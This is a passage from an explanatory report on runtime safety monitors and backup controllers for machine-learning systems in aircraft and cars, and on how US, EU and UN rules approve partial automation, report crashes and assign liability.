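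Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, choose smaller safety margins for low flying, or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch increased pilots' trust. One pilot said during development that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

### From a standard to flights with learned controllers

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), from the standards organisation ASTM, turns this architecture into requirements, mainly for uncrewed aircraft. An input manager handles incoming data, a safety monitor checks the limits, a switch selects which function is in control, and a recovery function can take over from the complex function. These four parts must meet the development level that the safety assessment requires, but the complex function need not, and its maker can update it after certification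 with few changes to the approval. The worked examples include ground-collision avoidance and an autopilot based on machine learning.

A verified recovery function could bring a learned component within the limit set by the draft aviation standard for machine learning by reducing the effect of a failure. F3269 still depends on a correct hazard assessment and leaves hardware and software integration to other processes.

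The best-known flight tests of a learned controller used the X-62A, a modified F-16. The Air Current describes the aircraft's "safety trips", which predate the learned software by more than two decades and monitor over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental controller and stabilises the aircraft before handing it to a safety pilot, so that the pilot does not take over an aircraft in trouble.

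In 2023 learned controllers flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against a piloted F-16. Edwards Air Force Base says the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph, and that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights. Without the automatic trips, the team would have needed another way to establish that each change was safe. The safety pilots never had to disengage the software during the dogfights, according to AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights, the rule of three would exclude only a rate of needed disengagements above about one in seven flights. The pilots' record also does not show how often the trips intervened.

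The X-62A flew with learned controllers again in 2025. Aerospace America reports that these had trained in simplified simulations to dodge incoming missiles.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can calculate a stopping distance, but it has no equally simple formula for whether the network can interpret a camera image. Engineers therefore also try to detect inputs that differ from the training data. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) explains a common measure of how well this works. It is the share of normal inputs that set off a false alarm when the detector is sensitive enough to catch 95% of abnormal ones, so a detector that can't tell the two apart scores about 95%.

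*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in synthetic images of a landing. The network was wrong on 20% of 2,212 test images. The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the intended approach. The second flagged images whose brightness, colour saturation or detail was extreme compared with the training images. The third looked for unusual values inside the network.

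| Monitor | Share of the network's errors caught | Share of all images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 23% | 21% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Values inside the network | 20% | 11% |
| All three together | 48% | 41% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have the same percentage in both columns, so only the one that used data from inside the network did clearly better than chance. Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors but also wrongly rejected 31% of all images. Among the images they accepted, the error rate fell only from 20% to about 18%.

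The image-property monitor did much better on deliberately damaged images. In the thickest fog it caught 96% of the errors by rejecting nearly every image, which is reasonable in those conditions. But the monitor helps little when the network misreads a clear image.

Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate their method, and better ones exist. They also judged each image separately, whereas a real system could compare successive images. But they conclude that such monitors still reject too much to be usable in safety-critical systems.

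### When the monitor has the same blind spot

The 90-metre rule works only if the obstacle is on the monitor's list. If that list comes from the network, the monitor will not detect the error when the network misses a stopped car. The position alarm on the *Royal Majesty* failed in much the same way, because it compared two positions that came from the same speed and compass readings.

A separate sensor helps, but less than multiplying the two miss rates would suggest. Suppose the network misses one obstacle in 10,000 and a second sensor misses one in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in 10 million. But if heavy spray causes 1% of the network's misses and also blinds the second sensor, both will miss about one obstacle in 900,000, roughly 11 times as many.

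In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) designed a check that does not use the network. It uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and a conventional geometric algorithm that groups the measured points into obstacles. The algorithm does not distinguish lorries from pedestrians, because a car should avoid hitting either. This makes it simple enough that the researchers could work out how tall an obstacle must be for the algorithm to detect it at a given distance.

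That distance also sets a maximum safe speed. If the check can guarantee detection only at 60 metres, a car with the braking in the earlier example must not exceed 24 m/s, or 86 km/h. At that speed it needs 12 + 48 = 60 metres to stop. This is a stronger basis for a speed limit than emergency braking like that in the Ford crashes. But Bansal and colleagues tested the response only in simulation, and the guarantee holds only under the conditions they specify for the lidar and the road.

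The backup can also receive bad data. If the F-16's navigation system failed, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks the systems it depends on and does not act if one has failed, which leaves the pilot without its protection.

### Vehicles that cannot simply stop

A factory robot can usually stop where it is, but an aeroplane can't stop in flight, and a car that stops in a motorway lane becomes a hazard. Hobbs and colleagues describe other safe states, such as a circle that an aircraft can fly repeatedly or an orbit that keeps a spacecraft clear of its neighbour. The monitor then has to ensure that the vehicle can always reach one of these states.

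A better safe state may, however, need a more complex backup. To pull onto the hard shoulder, for example, a car has to find it, check that it is empty and cross any lanes in between, which requires much of the perception that the backup was meant to do without.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that lets an unverified controller, even a neural network, propose escape plans and checks each one before accepting it. If a new plan fails, the vehicle still has the last one that passed. The controller that proposes the plans therefore doesn't need to be verified in advance, but the check still depends on an accurate model of the vehicle and its surroundings. For example, a plan to use the hard shoulder is no longer safe once another car has stopped there.

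### Why cars are harder than fighter jets

An F-16 rarely needs to fly within a second or two of hitting the ground, so Auto GCAS rarely has to intervene. Cars in traffic, however, often follow each other at less than their stopping distance. A driver who keeps a two-second gap at 30 m/s is 60 metres behind the next car but needs 90 metres to stop. A monitor that treated the car ahead as a stationary obstacle would brake constantly, and drivers would soon switch it off.

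Designers can instead assume that the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s². It then needs about 56 metres to stop, and a gap of 34 metres is enough. But if it changes lanes and reveals a stopped car 50 metres ahead, the backup cannot stop in time, because it needs 90 metres. No monitor that permits normal following distances can guarantee safety in this situation unless it can detect what is beyond the car in front.

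Makers can at least measure how often a monitor would intervene before they give it control. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) did this with a neural network that controlled a satellite in orbit. It ran the monitors in "shadow mode", which showed how they would have responded without letting them intervene. A carmaker could do the same across a large fleet and examine each proposed intervention to see whether the car was in danger. That would give a good estimate of how often the monitor would intervene unnecessarily. Missed hazards would be harder to count, because most of them leave no trace unless the car crashes.

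### Relying on the backup

A good backup may encourage over-reliance. A pilot who expects the aircraft to pull up automatically may fly lower, and a carmaker may release a weaker network because it expects the emergency brake to catch the network's mistakes. There seems to be little direct evidence on how often either happens, but both could offset some of the safety the backup adds.

If a backup fails in 2% of the cases where it is needed, people would have to need it 50 times as often to cancel out its benefit, compared with five times as often if it fails in 20%. If the 98% claim is right, over-reliance on a system like Auto GCAS is unlikely to cancel out its benefit. For a car's emergency brake that often fails at motorway speed, a much smaller drop in care by the driver or developer could do so.

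The 1.5-second limit probably helps here too. Auto GCAS acts so late, and pulls up so hard, that few pilots would choose it as a routine way to end a dive. It must also record data on every recovery, so a squadron could treat each one as a near miss and ask why the pilot needed it. Private drivers have no squadron to review their driving, but a car could record each time its backup intervened and withdraw hands-free driving after several interventions, as some attention monitors already do when a driver ignores their warnings.

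## Who checks the maker's safety claims?

A record of every time a backup system intervened helps outsiders judge a car only if they can see the record. In the United States, a carmaker can sell partial automation without first showing anyone its safety evidence. In Europe, an authority has to approve the design first. Aircraft makers need approval in both places, and makers of industrial machines usually certify their own products.

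### One car, two routes to market

In the US, carmakers self-certify that their cars meet federal safety standards. A company making a car with hands-free partial automation tests it against these standards, which cover things like brakes, lights and airbags, and fixes a label to each car certifying that it complies. No federal standard covers how partial automation steers or monitors the driver, so the certification doesn't cover either.

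In the EU, the maker applies for type approval to the authority of one member state, such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority. For partial automation, the maker has to explain how the system works, where it operates and how the company manages safety. A technical service, a testing organisation designated by the authority, examines the documents and tests the car on a track and on public roads. Approval in one member state is valid in all of them.

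| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What the maker submits before sale | Identification details, but no evidence about partial automation | Technical documents and a representative car |
| Who tests | The maker, though NHTSA may test cars already on sale | A technical service, for the authority |
| Who decides that the car can go on sale | The maker | The approval authority |
| After sale | The maker reports defects and certain crashes, and NHTSA can investigate and order a recall | The maker monitors the system and reports problems, and authorities can test cars and order a recall |
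| Software update | The maker can install it without approval if the car still meets the standards | The maker needs the authority's agreement first if the update affects something it approved |

Suppose the maker wants to let drivers look away for eight seconds instead of five before the first alert. In the US, it could send owners this change overnight. In Europe, it would first have to work out whether the change affects the approval and, if so, apply to extend it. The American system also allows faster repairs, such as the software update in Tesla's 2023 recall.

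Ford has sold BlueCruise both with and without government approval. American owners got it in 2021 without federal approval. European rules did not then allow hands-free partial automation, so Ford needed exemptions, which Britain and Germany granted in 2023. Approval does not guarantee that an assessor tests for the right weakness. Finding the flaw in Ford's attention timer, for example, would have required testing a series of short glances.

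### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, which do all of the driving. The rules do not cover assisted systems, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), so they will not change how authorities approve partial automation.

A maker will need an audited safety management system, credible tests, a recorder for safety data, and continuous monitoring after sale. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The law firm Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft centred on a safety case and set no numerical performance requirements. The draft stated, for example, that the system's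 driving "shall not cause a collision". Test driving alone cannot show whether a system is safe before it is sold, so an authority will have to judge the maker's argument, and its decision will depend on how well its staff can find gaps in that argument.

The forum adopted the same rules under two agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, which includes the EU countries, Britain and Japan, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. Under the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, countries do not have to recognise each other's approvals.

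UN Regulation 185, the version under the 1958 agreement, was not yet in force in December 2026. Countries have six months to object from the formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them object, which means at least 13 of the 62 parties. None of those that voted in June opposed it, so it will probably take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected it to take effect within about a month of the vote. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs.

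The US voted for the rules under the 1998 agreement, but the vote does not change American law, and Sidley thinks the country almost certainly won't copy the text into its regulations. One obstacle is that federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and self-certification depends on this. A maker can certify that its car stopped short of a target from 62 mph because anyone can repeat the test, but it can't sensibly certify by itself that its own argument about "unreasonable risk" is convincing.

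### What the US government was doing in late 2026

Most federal proposals concern driverless cars. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. NHTSA wants objective, repeatable tests but plans to begin by asking the public how to assess such vehicles, so binding requirements are probably years away. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated driving and replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework.

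Other proposals would remove obstacles for makers. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* describes one that would drop the requirement for a brake pedal in highly automated cars. In October NHTSA proposed easing some lighting requirements and standardising the cyan lamps that show a car has automated driving. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) notes that the lamps would remain optional.

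The proposal that matters most for partial automation would delay the automatic emergency braking deadline for most makers from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA proposed the change on 24 November, but the 2029 deadline stands until the agency issues a final rule, as Jacob explains in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* (2026). NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* nevertheless presents the proposal as an extension.

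NHTSA's reason is that 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. Makers may well need longer to fix this, but no federal rule prevents them from selling hands-free systems in the meantime, and both fatal BlueCruise crashes happened at high speed and at night. The federal government has no guidelines for partial automation either. The NTSB points out that all four versions of the federal automated-vehicle policy cover only Level 3 and above.

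### 2,439 reports from Tesla and 35 from Ford

The US does not require approval before sale, so it relies heavily on what regulators learn afterwards. Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required makers to report certain crashes in which partial automation was on within the previous 30 seconds. A crash must be reported if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was involved. However, a maker can report only the crashes it hears about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum that its staff were monitoring. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when the NTSB contacted the company.

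By December 2025, Tesla's 2,439 crash reports made up about 85% of the total, while nine makers had filed fewer than ten each. The NTSB found that 83% of Tesla's reports came from telematics, data that the cars send to the company. The NTSB's figures imply that all the other makers together learned of only about a quarter of their crashes this way. At least 16 of Ford's 35 reports came from drivers or their representatives.

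These numbers don't show which makers are safer. Suppose two makers each have 1,000 crashes that meet the criteria. The first maker's cars alert it to every airbag deployment, so it learns of 900 crashes. The second relies on owners and news reports, and learns of 50. The first would appear to have 18 times as many crashes, although the two are equally safe. The second maker also has a reason not to install the same technology, because its count would rise even if it had no more crashes than before.

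Detection may not explain the whole gap. Excluding reports from telematics, Tesla still filed about 415, roughly 12 times as many as Ford. Tesla owners may have driven many more miles with the system on, or they may crash more often per mile. Distinguishing these explanations would require mileage data, even if both companies detected crashes equally well.

Investigators also depend on makers for data from individual crashes. Without Ford's help, the NTSB and the police could not have established that BlueCruise was on. In 2024 NHTSA extended the recording period for crash recorders from 5 seconds to 20, but it did not add any data about automation. In 2025 it dropped a plan to propose adding such data. Since July 2024, the EU has required recorders in all new passenger cars to store the state of the car's safety systems, which the NTSB says effectively covers partial automation.

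The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require that new cars with partial automation have telematics that notify the maker of reportable crashes, and recorders that store whether the system was on, what alerts it gave and whether it had a fault. Both requests seem well founded. The emergency-call feature in the Philadelphia car dialled 911 automatically, so much of the technology already exists.

### Aircraft: rules for assistants first

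EASA is turning its guidance on learned components into rules in stages. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, came out in November 2025 and sets general standards for systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb reported that EASA had not yet answered them. A second proposal will apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation. Neither proposal was binding law as of September.

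EASA's guidance already covers more than the proposed rules. In June 2026 the agency published a draft concept paper that adds advanced automation (EASA's Level 3) and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Such software is harder to assess than a network trained on labelled images, because there may be no list of correct answers to test it against.

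In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA suggests questions to ask an applicant, including whether the human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. Boeing would have had difficulty showing this with its assessment of MCAS. EASA also suggests that software tools may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. This is reasonable in principle, but given the research on complacency, an authority that grants this exemption should ask for evidence that the checking continues.

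The FAA also approves aircraft designs before use, but its published position on AI is less detailed. In its July 2024 roadmap, the FAA proposes to work within existing approval processes, start with uses where a failure would do little harm, and rely on industry standards where it can. It treats components that stay fixed after training differently from those that keep learning in service. The roadmap is a plan rather than a rule, so it does not specify exactly what evidence an applicant needs.

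### Machines that keep learning

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, still lets makers certify most machines themselves. But if a safety function uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", the maker must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products.

If a factory replaces a robot's fence with a camera system whose network goes on learning from the people it sees, a notified body has to assess the system. The maker of a conventional light curtain could certify it without a notified body by following the relevant European standards.

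The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the rule covers a network that the maker trains and then freezes before sale. The term most naturally describes software that keeps changing. But the preamble justifies outside assessment partly on the grounds that the software depends on data and is opaque, which is also true of a frozen network. If the rule does not cover frozen networks, most of the learned safety functions that makers can currently justify might not need independent assessment.

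The regulation also requires software-based safety systems to record data about their safety decisions and keep it for one year. The car's automation module in Philadelphia kept two seconds of data. Anyone who changes a machine after sale in a way that creates a new hazard, including through software, takes on the maker's duties and must have the machine reassessed. A factory that retrains its own camera network could therefore become legally responsible for it.

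### What the AI Act requires, and of whom

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or override that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

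Making people aware of automation bias is a weak remedy, because training and instructions have not prevented it in experiments. The requirement for *effective* oversight could achieve more if assessors take it to mean that makers must test whether people catch the system's mistakes.

However, Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars, aircraft or, since July 2026, machinery. The Act divides products into two groups. Makers of products in the first group, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, must follow the Act itself. Makers in the second group, which includes cars and aircraft, follow their industry's own rules, and the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes those rules for AI safety components. The 2026 Omnibus, which amends the Act, moved machinery from the first group to the second, as Mondaq explains.

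| Product | Where the duties on AI come from | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Vehicle approval rules | Existing EU and UN rules apply |
| Aircraft | EASA's rules | First proposal not yet final |
| Machinery | Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 2027, with AI requirements to be added by 2 August 2028 |
| Lifts, toys, medical devices | The AI Act itself | Applies from 2 August 2028 |

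Lift makers have to comply from August 2028. For machinery, that date is the European Commission's deadline for adding equivalent duties to the industry's own rules. Cars and aircraft have no matching deadline. This division avoids making carmakers go through two approval systems, but protection against over-reliance then depends on how fully each industry's rules adopt Article 14.

Even a full copy of the Act's rules would fit private drivers poorly. Under the Act, an employer that uses a high-risk system must assign people with the necessary competence and training to oversee it. That duty does not apply to someone using a product privately, so nobody would have to train the driver.

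The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component". A function that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts automatically as high-risk if its failure would not endanger anyone. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, quality control is not a safety function, so the foundry's crack-detecting camera would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, even if the castings go into brakes.

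### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Courts examine a maker's claims only after somebody has been hurt. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver was looking for a phone he had dropped and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed.

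The victims' side argued that Tesla had let Autopilot run on roads it was not designed for and had oversold what it could do. Tesla blamed the driver alone. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. The driver had settled separately. In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had already said it would appeal, so the award may still change.

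Dividing the fault is more realistic than blaming only one side, since the driver was plainly careless and the design allowed it. But the verdict does not bind other juries, and a California jury cleared Tesla in another fatal Autopilot case in 2023. The verdict also came more than six years after the crash. The $243 million is about $120 for each of the two million cars in Tesla's 2023 recall, which may not be enough by itself to change a product that sells for thousands.

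Courts can demand evidence. The victims' lawyers said Tesla had failed to hand over data the car had sent to the company soon after the crash, and their expert recovered a copy from the car's computer. Tesla denied deliberately hiding the data.

A new EU directive makes such evidence easier to obtain. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A court can order a maker to disclose evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the maker refuses. A maker can also be liable for a defect it introduces through an update.

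### Should somebody independent approve the system first?

An independent assessment costs less per unit when the maker sells more units. A €1 million assessment adds €5 to the cost of each car if the maker sells 200,000 cars. A €100,000 assessment of a camera system adds €5,000 to the cost of each system if a small firm sells 20. This is a good reason to reserve independent assessment for functions that can kill or seriously injure people, as the Machinery Regulation is meant to do.

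Slow approval of a product that prevents crashes, such as emergency braking, leaves some people unprotected and can lead to deaths. This argument for faster approval is weak for partial automation, because Cicchino found no reduction in crashes from it. The argument is stronger for repairs, so an authority could let makers install urgent fixes at once and review the fixes afterwards, provided the maker can restore the old version.

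The most serious objection is that the assessor may not be good enough. Few people can judge a large neural network, and the companies that build them can usually pay those people more than an assessor can. Type approval has also failed badly with conventional software. Volkswagen sold millions of approved diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Researchers exposed this by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. A maker of partial automation could likewise tune its system to a known set of test situations, even without intending to cheat.

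A maker that assesses itself has a conflict of interest, because it loses sales if it finds a serious problem late. Outside assessment reduces that conflict but doesn't remove it, since the maker usually pays the technical service and can choose which country to apply in. The US Federal Aviation Administration delegated checks on the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and the case shows that formal approval gives little assurance when the authority does not see the important tests.

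Independent assessment is most useful for faults that an assessor can find in days, such as an attention timer that resets after a short glance, a hands-free mode that stays available in roadworks, or emergency braking that the driver can switch off. Finding these faults doesn't require a billion miles of driving or access to the neural network's weights. An assessor is much less likely to find a rare failure to recognise a stopped car, so approval also needs to come with crash reports, mileage and recorded data that the authority can inspect without the maker's help.

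The authority, rather than the maker, could also choose the technical service and pay it from a levy on all makers. The service would then have less reason to please the company whose car it is testing. If it also varied its tests from one car to the next, makers would find it harder to design cars specifically to pass them.
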